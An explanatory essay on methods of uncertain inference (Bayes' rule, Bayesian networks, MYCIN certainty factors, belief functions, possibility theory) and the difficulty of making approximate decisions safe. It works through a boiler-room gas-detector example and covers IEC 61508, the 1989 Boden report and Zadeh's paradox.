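# Uncertain inference in safety-relevant systems: the methods, and why approximate decisions are hard to make safe

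## What uncertain inference is, and what safety demands of it

Uncertain inference means drawing a conclusion, usually with a number attached, from inconclusive evidence. A diagnostic program does this when it ranks possible infections from a patient's symptoms, as does a car's software when it labels a blurred shape as a pedestrian. There are several methods, of which probability theory is the oldest. Certainty factors are numbers from -1 to 1 that show support for or doubt about a rule-based program's conclusions, while belief functions spread support over sets of possibilities. Fuzzy logic represents concepts without sharp boundaries, such as "near" or "hot". Models trained on examples often give a confidence score with each answer.

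A mistaken conclusion may do little harm if a person has time to check it, but the risk is greater when the system acts on it by shutting a valve or applying a brake. Safety engineers are used to equipment whose duties are stated exactly. Much of their method depends on being able to tell whether the equipment did its duty, so it is poorly suited to a system that may be only roughly right.

### From evidence to action

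For example, a boiler room with a natural-gas supply might have two gas sensors feeding a controller that can sound an alarm and close the supply valve. Sensor A hangs near the ceiling, where natural gas collects because it is lighter than air. Sensor B sits next to the pipe joint most likely to leak. Either sensor can miss gas that is present or respond to something else, such as solvent vapour from an open tin of paint. The controller can detect a leak only through these two readings.

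Those readings are the evidence. The designer must then choose a representation of uncertainty, meaning the kind of number that will stand for "A points fairly strongly to a leak". A combination rule merges the indications from A and B, which is harder if a single cause, such as a tin of paint, can set off both. The result is a graded conclusion, say 0.7 in favour of a leak. Because the valve can only be open or closed, a final rule must turn the 0.7 into an action.

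AI researchers described much the same path in the 1980s. Saffiotti, in *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty*, borrowed a four-part scheme: the basic statements with their certainties and utilities (how good or bad each outcome would be), the reports of new evidence, the mechanism that updates the certainties, and the mechanism that reaches a decision. Saffiotti thought the updating mechanism "pivotal to any theory". Paul Cohen objected, in the *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"* by Clark, Baldwin and colleagues, that it is pivotal only to a theory of updating. He argued that researchers should worry less about how much to believe and more about what to do. Cohen had looked through about fifty papers from a recent workshop on uncertainty in AI, and roughly half mentioned no application.

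Where safety is concerned, Cohen's position is the stronger one. If the same inference reaches a conclusion of 0.7 in two plants, the valve closes in the one where the designer set the threshold at 0.5 and stays open in the one where the designer set it at 0.9, so the people in the two plants are not equally safe.

### Chance, ignorance and vagueness

The number 0.7 can express chance, ignorance or vagueness. Two readings of the same room from sensor A differ a little by chance, because electrical noise and moving air make its output jitter. Ignorance is different because there is a fact to discover. For example, a decorator may have painted over the inlet of sensor B last week, and the designer and the controller don't know whether this happened until somebody checks with a torch. Vagueness comes from the words themselves. If the operating manual tells staff to cut the supply when a leak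 is "serious", they can know the gas concentration to three decimal places and still disagree about whether the word applies.

Jim Baldwin, one of the commentators in Clark and colleagues, distinguished missing data from incompletely defined concepts. When data are missing, a further fact would settle the question, as further evidence might settle whether a defendant committed a crime. No further fact will settle a question that depends on an incompletely defined concept, such as "a safe nuclear plant", one of Baldwin's examples.

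Fuzzy logic handles vagueness with a degree of membership, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well a value fits a vague concept. Baldwin suggested reading it as a vote. If 60 out of 100 operators would call a given leak serious, its membership in "serious leak" is 0.6. This number describes how operators use the word "serious", not the probability of an explosion. If a designer uses it as a probability in a formula, sensors will not detect the mistake.

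Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty and can do everything the alternatives do, and do it better. On this view, vagueness does not need its own mathematics. The voting reading gives this view some support, since 0.6 is also the probability that a randomly chosen operator would say "serious". But that probability is still about operators, and someone has to keep track of what the number refers to, whichever mathematics the designer prefers.

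Chance and ignorance are easy to confuse too, because a single probability can express either. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, also writing in Clark and colleagues, pointed out that a probability of one half models a fair coin well but total ignorance badly. They preferred possibility theory, which gives each statement two numbers and so can represent "entirely possible and not at all certain". In the boiler room, a conclusion of 0.5 might come from two working sensors that disagree, or from a default value the controller uses when both cables are loose. If the cables are loose, a technician is needed, and perhaps the valve should be shut until the technician arrives.

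Statisticians call chance "aleatoric" uncertainty and ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty, and they usually say that more data reduces only the epistemic kind. The line between the two depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that somebody who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise notes that a richer model can explain some noise as structure. If the boiler-room engineers start logging humidity, they may find that part of sensor A's jitter varies with it.

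Some uncertainty also remains no matter how much of the usual data a system collects. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a short proof, using a case in which a hidden fact with two equally likely values determines the answer and the data collected in use carries no trace of that fact. The uncertainty stays at log 2, or one bit, however many examples come in, but a single observation made by a different route removes all of it. The boiler room could easily have such a gap. If gas can pool in an alcove that neither sensor reaches, ten years of readings from A and B will contain nothing about the alcove, but a technician with a handheld meter can check it in a minute. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) sensibly concludes that nobody should call uncertainty reducible without stating the resource that would reduce it.

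### Where approximation enters

Designers face uncertainty. They use approximation to deal with it, or simply tolerate approximation, which enters the path at several points.

The inputs are inexact because sensors drift, transmission adds noise, and converting a voltage into "high" or "low" discards information. The model or rule is also inexact. The rule "if both sensors read high, there is a leak" holds on most days but fails on the day of the paint tin. Saffiotti listed simplifications that ignore such uncertainty, such as taking an uncertain measurement as exact, filling in a default for a missing value, or applying a rule that usually holds as if it always did. Every real system ignores some of its uncertainty in this way, often without harm.

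The computation may also be inexact, even when the model is right. John Lemmer, in Clark and colleagues, points out that ten yes-or-no facts that can occur in any combination have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 joint outcomes, and a full probability distribution needs a number for each. Twenty such facts need more than a million. Designers therefore assume that facts are independent, or use shortcuts. According to Saffiotti, very few of the AI systems called "Bayesian" rigorously applied Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives; most used approximate formulas derived from it.

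It helps to distinguish these sources of error because they have different remedies. For example, a faster processor won't correct a wrong rule, nor will a better sensor correct a false assumption of independence. There is also no reason to expect the errors to cancel. A sensor that reads low, a rule that ignores the alcove and a formula that understates weak evidence would all make a missed leak more likely.

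Designers also tolerate some error in the output. They may decide, for instance, that the detector need not estimate the gas concentration closely as long as it closes the valve well before the mixture can explode, and that one needless shut-off a year is acceptable. An action chosen on those terms is an approximate decision, which rests on a graded or inexact conclusion that somebody has accepted as good enough. Unlike sensor error, this tolerance is chosen by the designers, who can be asked to justify it.

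### What safety engineers mean by safe

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as gas gathering in the boiler room. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. In its overview of the standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk.

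A safety function is meant to bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) separates the requirement for what the function does from the requirement for how likely it is to be performed satisfactorily. In IEC's model specification, a valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent the rupture of a pressure vessel. This can be checked with a stopwatch and a pressure gauge. But "Close the valve if there is probably a serious leak" can't be checked with any instrument until someone defines "probably" and "serious".

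The safety integrity level, or SIL, grades how dependable a safety function must be, from 1 to 4. SIL 1 means cutting the risk by a factor of 10 to 100. The required factor rises tenfold with each level, so SIL 4 means a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. In IEC's worked example, a plant without protection would have a fatal accident about once in 10 years. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction of 80 makes the accident rarer, once in 800 years, but no less deadly.

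Functions fail in two broad ways. A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or chance, as when a sensor's heating element burns out, and engineers can assign it a failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or data, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists incorrect or incomplete sensor inputs among the conditions that can reveal such a fault.

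Designers in the 1970s concentrated on random failures, and IEC explains the SIL concept as a response to the growing importance of systematic ones. It cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which found that the primary cause was in the specification in 44 percent of cases. More than 60 percent of the failures were already in the system before it entered service. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, and the incidents involved chemical and petroleum plant and machinery, not reasoning programs. The finding is still relevant to uncertain inference because so much of the system is specification: the rules, the probabilities, the boundaries of vague terms, and the threshold for action. If a wrong rule makes the boiler-room controller assign a real leak a probability of 0.2, the number makes the error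 look random, but the failure is systematic and the same readings will produce it again.

Finally, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Expert systems and the first alarms

People began to worry about putting uncertain inference in charge of dangerous equipment with the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules gathered from human specialists. Much of the research effort went into choosing numbers to represent uncertainty. *The evolution of knowledge systems*, an editorial of the time in the *Knowledge Engineering Review*, complained that the dispute over how to calculate uncertainty had overshadowed the question of whether precise calculation mattered in practice.

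In 1989 a working party of the Council for Science and Society, a British charity, published *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems*. Margaret Boden chaired it, and the book became known as the Boden report. Tebbutt (1989), in *Expert systems present a moral maze*, passed on its list of ways in which such a system can fail:

- its information may be wrong
- its rules may be unreliable
- a term may mean one thing in the system and another to the user
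- an unexpected input may throw the program off
- the people affected may not share the values built into it

More accurate calculation would not resolve any of these. The clash over terms is an example of the harm vagueness can cause. The clash over values arises at the last step, when a conclusion is turned into an action.

The working party was most worried about systems that act with no human in the decision loop, above all military ones. It wrote that nobody could test battle-management systems in a realistic setting, so nobody would know whether they worked until it was too late (quoted in Tebbutt, *Will we let expert systems into our lives?*, about 1988). Yet its overall verdict was mild. The members were pleasantly surprised to find few dangerous applications, and their thirteen recommendations covered education, industry standards and codes of practice. Richard Thomas, a reviewer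 in *Book reviews* (1990), thought the report would have carried far more authority if it had been able to rule out safety-critical uses altogether.

Fox (1990) argued in *Safe expert systems* that inference is "only part of the story" and that the decision procedure around it, which determines what gets done, is equally important. A sound procedure has to weigh the costs and benefits of each action, settle how much information is enough to act on safely, and cope when later information overturns an earlier belief. Fox did not think that classical decision theory, which picks the action with the best expected value, was enough by itself, because it is inflexible when something unanticipated happens. It also offers little help in recognising that a decision is due or in working out the options.

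Fox's other demand was about responsibility. If a decision leads to an error, people must be able to establish the reasons for it, and where practical a skilled supervisor should be able to override the system. Fox feared both a catastrophe and the possibility that nobody could find its cause. After an explosion in the boiler room, investigators would want to know whether a sensor, the combination rule or the threshold was at fault, and they could not work this out if the controller had stored only its final value of 0.4.

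J. E. Nicholls, a computer scientist at Oxford who also reviewed the Boden report in 1990, argued that few users can evaluate the chain of steps that an expert system prints out, so the printout tends to make the answer look more correct than it is. I think the two positions are compatible only if the printout goes to someone who can use it, such as an auditor with time and training. A hurried operator may be better off without it.

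### Does imprecision disqualify a system?

*Guest Editorial* (Robertson, 1997), which introduces a set of papers on safety and knowledge-based systems, observes that some of these systems may give incorrect information, while others, such as fuzzy logic controllers, give imprecise information. Robertson adds that this is "not always a bad thing". An imprecise answer may be enough to choose the right action, and occasional inaccuracy may be acceptable in a system that supports an operator instead of replacing one. Whether there is a safety problem depends on the context of use, which should shape both the system's architecture and the argument for its safety.

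If a valve should close whenever the concentration exceeds a certain level, an estimate that varies between two and three times that level does no harm. All measurements are imprecise, and engineers have long built safe equipment that relies on them.

The stricter view is that a system allowed to be inexact should not be used in a safety function. Thomas leaned that way, as did several safety engineers in a mailing-list debate in 2000. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, summarised the engineers' advice as removing the AI, isolating it or declining the job. The case for this view rests on the difficulty of defining correctness. Nicholls noted that ideas of what counts as correct for a knowledge-based program were still imperfect. Without a definition of error, nobody can count errors or show that they are rare enough for a SIL. Ravetz,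 reviewing a 1989 book on the reliability of expert systems, picked out a line that describes the difficulty: "we want them to do perfectly things that we don't really understand".

A ban also has a weakness, because it does not remove the uncertainty. If a plain switch replaced the boiler-room controller and closed the valve whenever sensor A passed a fixed level, the leak would be no easier to see. The switch would still infer a leak from inconclusive evidence, but its designer would no longer write the uncertainty down. The switch's advantage is that people can state its behaviour exactly and test it.

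Standards bodies have been moving towards conditional acceptance. Edition 2 of IEC 61508 is still the published edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for edition 3. The draft scope of edition 3's first part, which BSI has posted for comment, sorts software algorithms into technology classes tied to the term "artificial intelligence". The standard would apply directly to class I, and to class II only with the additional requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

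Robertson and the stricter engineers disagree mainly about whether anyone can specify exactly, in advance, which outputs would be dangerous, and then show that the system avoids them. This looks feasible for the boiler room, because an explosive concentration of gas is a physical quantity. The Boden working party had reason to doubt that it could be done for a battlefield system that has to tell a threat from a flock of birds.

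## Weighing evidence with probabilities, certainty factors and belief functions

Suppose the boiler room has a leak in 1 percent of the controller's checks. Each sensor alarms with probability 0.9 if there is a leak and 0.05 if there isn't. The designer can combine two such readings with probabilities, certainty factors or belief functions. These methods share some of their arithmetic, but when both sensors alarm they can give values of 0.77 and 0.997 for a leak, because they treat the rarity of leaks differently.

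### Two alarms and two silences

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow with counts. Of 10,000 checks, about 100 coincide with a leak, and sensor A alarms in 90 of those. It also alarms in 495 of the 9,900 checks without a leak. So 90 of the 585 alarms are genuine, which gives a probability of 0.154 that an alarm indicates a leak. The sensor is fairly good, but leaks are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones by more than five to one.

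With a second sensor, it is quicker to use odds, the probability of a leak divided by the probability of no leak. The odds start at 1 to 99. An alarm is 18 times as likely with a leak as without one (0.9 ÷ 0.05), so each alarm multiplies the odds by 18, the likelihood ratio. After alarms from both A and B, the odds are 324 to 99, a leak probability of 0.766.

The second multiplication is valid only if the sensors are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether there is a leak, A's reading doesn't help us predict B's.

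A silent sensor lowers the odds of a leak in the same way. A sensor stays silent with probability 0.1 when there is a leak and 0.95 when there isn't, so one silent sensor multiplies the odds by about 0.105 and lowers the probability of a leak from 0.01 to 0.00106. If two sensors are treated as independent, silence from both lowers it to about 0.00011.

Suppose an engineer moves both sensors to a cabinet in the corridor, where they draw air from the boiler room through a single sampling line. Dust can block the line, and then neither sensor detects anything. In the extreme case, every miss and every false alarm comes from the line, so the sensors always agree. B's silence then adds no information to A's, so the right figure is still 0.00106, more than nine times what the controller calculates.

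The controller makes the same mistake with alarms, giving 0.766 where the right figure is 0.154, but that causes only a needless shut-off. The error about silence is dangerous because the valve stays open and nobody has a reason to look in the room. If a technician does look and finds the line blocked, the silent readings carry no information and the probability of a leak goes back to 0.01.

### Bayesian networks

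A Bayesian network can represent such a shared cause. It is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, plus a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. In the boiler room, "leak" and "line blocked" would each have an arrow to sensor A and another to sensor B.

Suppose the line is blocked 5 percent of the time, and a blocked line silences both sensors. To keep each sensor's overall alarm rates at 0.9 with a leak and 0.05 without one, the tables must set its alarm rates when the line is clear to 0.947 and 0.053. If both sensors are silent, the probability of a leak is then 0.00059, about five times the figure for independent sensors and a little over half the figure for sensors that always agree.

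The same network gives the probability that the line is blocked. Two silent readings raise it only from 0.05 to 0.056, because the sensors are normally silent. The readings therefore give almost no warning of a blockage, even though a blockage makes them worthless. A flow meter on the line would give that warning, and the designer could add it to the network as a fifth variable.

The network needs ten numbers, while the independent model needs only five, which are the chance of a leak and two rates for each sensor. A complete table of the joint probabilities of all four variables would need 15, so the network's reduction is small here, but it grows quickly in larger systems as long as each variable has few direct causes. Each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the size of a variable's table. Some of the numbers are also hard to find. The manufacturer can supply a detection rate, but perhaps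 nobody has recorded how often the sampling line clogs.

Computing time depends on the shape of the diagram. If no two variables are connected by more than one path, and each has few direct causes, the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Shared causes, such as the sampling line, create loops, and exact calculation in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Any computer can handle four variables easily. With hundreds of heavily interlinked variables, the designer may have to accept an approximate answer and account for the error it adds.

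A missing arrow in a network is a claim of independence, and it can mislead a safety engineer. Reviewers can check each arrow that is drawn, but a cause that nobody thought of has no arrow to check. The calculated result, 0.00011, is wrong but looks as precise as a correct one would.

### Certainty factors

MYCIN was a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Its knowledge consisted of rules of the form "if this evidence, then this hypothesis", each with a certainty factor. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who devised the factors, wanted something simpler to compute than probabilities. If two rules support the same hypothesis with factors a and b, MYCIN combines them as

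a + b(1 − a).

When two rules support a hypothesis, the second, with factor b, closes a fraction b of the gap between the first rule's factor and 1. Two rules with factors of 0.6 therefore give 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, and their order makes no difference. Two rules against a hypothesis combine in the same way with the signs reversed. When the signs differ, MYCIN divides the sum of the factors by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values, so 0.8 and −0.5 give 0.6.

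Shortliffe and Buchanan meant a factor such as 0.84 to measure a change in belief, not an 84 percent chance. By their original definition, a positive factor is the fraction of the distance from the old probability to 1 that the evidence covers, and a negative factor is the fraction of the distance to 0. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that this definition does not fit the combination rule. (The paper dates from the mid-1980s. Like several others from that decade's AI workshops on uncertainty, it carries the 2013 date of its online edition.) Under the definition, the conclusion can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Take a hypothesis with a probability of 0.4, one piece of evidence with a factor of 0.7 and another with −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41.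 If the unfavourable evidence comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

Heckerman therefore dropped the definition and kept the properties the factors were supposed to have, such as indifference to order. Any probabilistic quantity with those properties is a rescaled likelihood ratio. Such a quantity also requires the pieces of evidence to be conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, which is the same assumption that failed for the sampling line. Wise (2013), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, also found an independence assumption, hidden by the notation, in the rule for two supporting factors, and pointed out that MYCIN's designers had set out to avoid such assumptions.

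One of Heckerman's rescalings reproduces MYCIN's rule exactly. For favourable evidence, it sets the certainty factor to 1 minus 1 divided by the likelihood ratio. A boiler-room alarm with a likelihood ratio of 18 therefore has a factor of 0.944, and two alarms together have a factor of 0.997. For the same alarms, Bayes' rule gave probabilities of 0.154 and 0.766. Both calculations are correct, but the results differ because the certainty factor measures how strongly the alarms point to a leak and leaves out how rare leaks are.

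The choice of definition matters when an engineer has to supply the numbers. If a leak has a prior probability of 0.01, a combined factor of 0.84 raises it to about 0.84 under the original definition but only to about 0.06 under Heckerman's. An engineer who answers the question "How strongly does this alarm suggest a leak?" could have either definition in mind. Heckerman reports that the builders of early versions of MYCIN asked experts similarly vague questions. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* (2014) also stresses that the factors represent changes in belief.

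Certainty factors have other weaknesses that matter for safety. MYCIN does not apply a rule when the evidence counts against the rule's premise. Take the rule "if the ventilation fan is running, gas is not building up". Evidence that the fan has stopped should increase concern about gas, but MYCIN's method leaves the level of concern unchanged. Certainty factors are also unreliable when a hypothesis has more than one rival. Heckerman showed that the independence conditions do not generally all hold at once for three or more mutually exclusive explanations that cover every case. The boiler room has three such explanations: a gas leak, solvent vapour, or neither.

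Shortcuts in the software can discard evidence too. Ginsberg (2013), in *Implementing Probabilistic Reasoning*, describes a cut-off in EMYCIN, a tool for building expert systems with MYCIN's inference method. EMYCIN skips any rule that would change a conclusion's certainty factor by 0.2 or less. Five rules of strength 0.2, all pointing to a leak, would combine to 0.67 under MYCIN's formula, but EMYCIN skips all five if it considers them one at a time.

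### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed belief functions for cases where evidence supports a set of possibilities without favouring any one of them. For each source of evidence, the method divides one unit of support, called mass, among sets of possibilities. If sensor A supports a leak to degree 0.6 and supports nothing else, then 0.6 goes to the set {leak} and the other 0.4 to {leak, no leak}. The 0.4 is uncommitted and does not count against a leak.

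A statement's belief is the total mass on sets that guarantee it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets that allow it. Here the belief in a leak is 0.6 and the plausibility is 1. If both sensor cables are loose, all the mass stays uncommitted, so the belief is 0 and the plausibility is still 1.

Dempster's rule combines two sources. It multiplies each mass from the first source by each mass from the second, and assigns the product to the possibilities that the two sets have in common. Some pairs have nothing in common, and the total of their products, K, measures the conflict. The rule throws K away and divides everything else by 1 − K so that the masses again sum to 1:

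m(X) = [sum of m<sub>1</sub>(Y) × m<sub>2</sub>(Z) over all Y and Z whose overlap is X] ÷ (1 − K).

If sensor B also gives a support of 0.6, the mass on a leak is 0.36 from the two commitments together, plus 0.24 from A's commitment with B's uncommitted mass, plus 0.24 from B's commitment with A's uncommitted mass. The total is 0.84, with 0.16 uncommitted and no conflict. Certainty factors give the same result, and Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) notes that the two formulas are identical for simple support of this kind.

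The masses can also come from the sensors' error rates. Each sensor can be modelled as truthful 85 percent of the time, stuck on alarm 5 percent of the time and dead 10 percent of the time, which matches its alarm rates of 0.9 with a leak and 0.05 without one. An alarm rules out a dead sensor. Of the remaining 0.90, the truthful 0.85 points to a leak, so the mass on a leak is 0.85 ÷ 0.90 = 0.944. Two alarms raise that mass to 0.997. If the designer then adds the rarity of leaks as a third source, with 0.01 on a leak and 0.99 on no leak, Dempster's rule combines the three to give 0.766, the same result as Bayes' rule.

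| Readings | Probability of a leak | Certainty factor for a leak | Belief and plausibility of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.154 | 0.944 | 0.944 and 1 |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | 0.766 | 0.997 | 0.997 and 1 |
| Two silences, independent sensors | 0.00011 | −0.989 | 0 and 0.011 |
| Two silences, sensors that always agree | 0.00106 | −0.895 | 0 and 0.105 |

The certainty factors in the table use Heckerman's rescaling, and the belief functions leave out how rare leaks are. In the last two rows, wrongly assuming independence makes a leak look about nine times less likely or less plausible. Switching from probabilities to belief functions therefore does not correct for the shared line. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* offers a more general rule, with Dempster's as a special case, but the designer must then specify how the sources depend on each other,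 which still requires knowing about the shared line.

Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, argues that belief functions differ from Bayesian probability in what they condition on. A belief function does not condition on the parts of the evidence that have no stated probabilities. This makes the method attractive when nobody knows how common leaks are, but risky when somebody does know and the controller's display shows 0.997.

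Belief functions are also very sensitive to possibilities that the designer rounds down to zero. Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, discuss Shafer's example, in which Fred says that the streets are not icy. Fred speaks carefully and accurately 80 percent of the time and carelessly otherwise, so the belief in his claim is 0.8. If the model allows even a tiny chance that the streets are icy although Fred was careful, perhaps because he misheard the question, the belief drops from 0.8 to 0. Applied strictly, the definition would lead a designer to ignore every fallible sensor. In practice the designer avoids this by declaring some failures impossible, and a safety engineer should ask for a list of them.

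The number of sets also grows quickly. Four yes-or-no facts have 16 joint outcomes, which form 65,536 sets, counting the empty one. Designers usually use only a few simple kinds of set.

### Two near-exclusions that make a certainty

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, put forward the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, two equally reliable doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, while the second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour.

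*Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) goes through the arithmetic. The first doctor's diagnosis of meningitis and the second's of concussion are incompatible, so their product, 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, counts as conflict. Each doctor's main diagnosis also conflicts with the other's mention of a tumour, which adds 0.0099 twice and brings the total conflict K to 0.9999. The remaining 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 goes to a tumour, and dividing this by 1 − K gives exactly 1. The combined result is therefore that the patient certainly has a tumour, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

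One gas analyser in a plant might assign 0.99 to methane and 0.01 to carbon monoxide, while another assigns 0.99 to solvent vapour and 0.01 to carbon monoxide. The combined output would be carbon monoxide with certainty, and it would not show that the analysers disagreed. This might lead to the wrong procedure, when the sensible response is to find out why they disagree.

One reply is that Dempster's rule correctly combined absurd inputs. The first doctor gave concussion a mass of zero and the second gave meningitis a mass of zero, so if both are entirely right, only the tumour is left. Bayes' rule gives the same result if the doctors' numbers are used as likelihoods and the three diseases start out equally probable. The zeros cause this result. If each doctor moves just 0.001 from the favoured diagnosis to the excluded one, the tumour falls from 1 to about 0.05, and meningitis and concussion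 rise to about 0.48 each.

*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) describes several repairs. An analyst can discount each source for unreliability before combining them. Cutting each doctor's masses by a tenth and leaving the remainder uncommitted lowers the mass on a tumour to 0.01 and gives the other two diagnoses 0.47 each. Another rule treats conflict as lack of information and moves the 0.9999 to the set of all three diseases. A version without the final division leaves the 0.9999 on the empty set. This may be the most useful option for a safety engineer, because a program can detect that mass as a sign that the sources or the list of diseases must be wrong.

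Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 by remodelling the example. R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through a remodelled version that gives the tumour a plausibility of 0.019 and the other two diagnoses 0.99 each. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original open. That is true, but the objection is weak if the original modelled two fallible doctors badly.

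*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, which also favours a rival rule, raises a stronger objection. People often advise checking the level of conflict before trusting the result, but no theory settles in advance how much conflict is too much. Low conflict doesn't guarantee a sound result either. In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han give a case in which the second doctor's report is informative and contradicts the first, yet the combined result equals the first doctor's report whether the conflict is large or small. This happens because the first doctor has given no mass to any set that contains the third disease, which cancels everything distinctive in the second report. A redundant sensor's report could be cancelled in the same way without exceeding a limit on conflict.

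Dezert and colleagues also tried to settle the matter with electronics. Using a version of Zadeh's example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1, they represented the masses as currents through three lights, then switched on two circuits together. The combined shares were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, far from the certainty that Dempster's rule produces. They conclude that the rule is inconsistent with nature. But currents from two branches add up, so the experiment was bound to give an average. The combined currents also came from circuit-simulation software. Averaging would be a poor rule for the boiler room, where two independent alarms should count for more than one.

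Philippe Smets, a supporter of belief functions, wrote that using them and Dempster's rule blindly "can be very dangerous indeed". Judea Pearl, a leading developer of Bayesian networks, quotes him in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*.

### Intervals and possibilities

Designers who do not trust a single number can use an interval probability, also called an imprecise probability. They carry every acceptable value through the calculation and keep the lowest and highest results. For example, if estimates of the chance of a leak range from 0.001 to 0.05, two independent alarms raise it to between 0.24 and 0.94.

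Intervals can also deal with unknown dependence. Wise and Henrion set out the limits on a joint probability when nobody knows how two events are related. If each sensor misses a leak with probability 0.1, the probability that both miss it can be anything from 0, if they never fail together, to 0.1, if they always do. Without a leak, both are silent with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95. After two silences in the boiler room, the probability of a leak is therefore between 0 and 0.0011. The 0.00011 from the independent calculation is near the bottom of that range, and the figure for sensors that always agree is near the top. An engineer who uses the upper limit is safe even without knowing about the sampling line.

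However, the interval may be too wide to help. Under the same assumptions, the probability of a leak after two alarms could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1. The lower limit is below the 0.154 from a single alarm, so the second alarm may have given the controller no information. An interval also moves the difficulty to the next step, deciding how to act on the conclusion.

Possibility theory gives each statement two numbers, its possibility and its necessity. A possibility of 1 means that nothing counts against the statement. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities, whereas probability theory adds the probabilities of A and B if they cannot both happen. The necessity of a statement is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite.

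Suppose the designer decides that a silent sensor reduces the possibility of a leak to 0.1. A common way to combine sources is to take the smallest possibility, so any number of silent sensors also gives 0.1. Repeated readings through a blocked line therefore do not wrongly reduce the possibility further. However, agreement between independent sensors does not reduce it either, so adding a second sensor might not improve the calculated result.

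Zadeh's example of the doctors is also a problem for possibility theory. If the program takes the smaller of the doctors' possibilities for each disease, meningitis and concussion get 0 and a tumour gets 0.01. Such low values for every disease are a useful warning that the sources conflict. If the program then rescales the highest value to 1, the tumour becomes fully possible, the others remain impossible, and the paradox returns. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* avoids this by assessing each doctor's opinion separately, and gives the tumour a possibility and a necessity of 0.01 each. This requires the paper's own extended theory, because in the standard theory any statement with a necessity above 0 must have a possibility of 1.

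### What happened when researchers compared the methods

In the 1980s many AI researchers thought the choice of method hardly affected the results. Wise and Henrion could find no experimental test of this belief, so they designed one. They took a set of rules and found the probability distribution with maximum entropy, the one that adds the least information beyond the rules. They updated it with the data for a case and used the result as the reference answer. They then translated the rules and data into each rival system, ran it, translated its conclusions back into probabilities and measured the error.

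Their example was a rule set for diagnosing nuclear reactor accidents, with 18 propositions and four kinds of accident. In each of four tests, they set the symptoms of one accident to 95 percent and all other symptoms to 5 percent. Fuzzy set theory and, to a lesser degree, MYCIN pushed the probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Belief functions did slightly worse than random guessing, partly because the error measure penalised wide intervals, and they suggested a fairer test was needed. For a single rule, they also found that when evidence lowered the premise's probability below its starting value, MYCIN made the conclusion less likely as the rule got stronger. They called the reactor results primarily illustrative, since they came from four tests on one rule set.

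The reference answer used for scoring matters even more than the small sample. Given only the rates for each sensor in the boiler room, the maximum-entropy distribution makes the sensors conditionally independent, and its reference answer for two silent sensors would be 0.00011. A method that made the same mistake about the sampling line would get a perfect score. The experiment tests how well a method handles the information it is given, so it misses the most dangerous error in the boiler room, which comes from missing information.

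Wise widened the test to 36 small rule sets and six systems, with a score of 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for random guessing. On their worst rule sets, a simplified probability method that assumed conditional independence averaged 0.64 and MYCIN averaged 0.52. Three other systems did worse than guessing on some sets. Wise also modified a version of MYCIN to take account of evidence against a rule's premise. This corrected a real flaw, but the worst score fell to 0.01, because that flaw had partly cancelled out MYCIN's second flaw of using only one item of evidence when a rule has several conditions. Engineers who maintain an approximate system can therefore make the whole less accurate by correcting one part of it.

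Builders of expert systems often replied that they did not rely on the theoretical definitions but tuned the numbers until the system worked. Wise, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, tested that defence by finding the best possible settings for 109 small networks, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. The average error was 0.048 for MYCIN and 0.047 for PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration. A weighted sum of the evidence also averaged 0.048. A model with a separate number for each combination of evidence reduced the error to 0.006, even though it treated the two pieces of evidence as independent.

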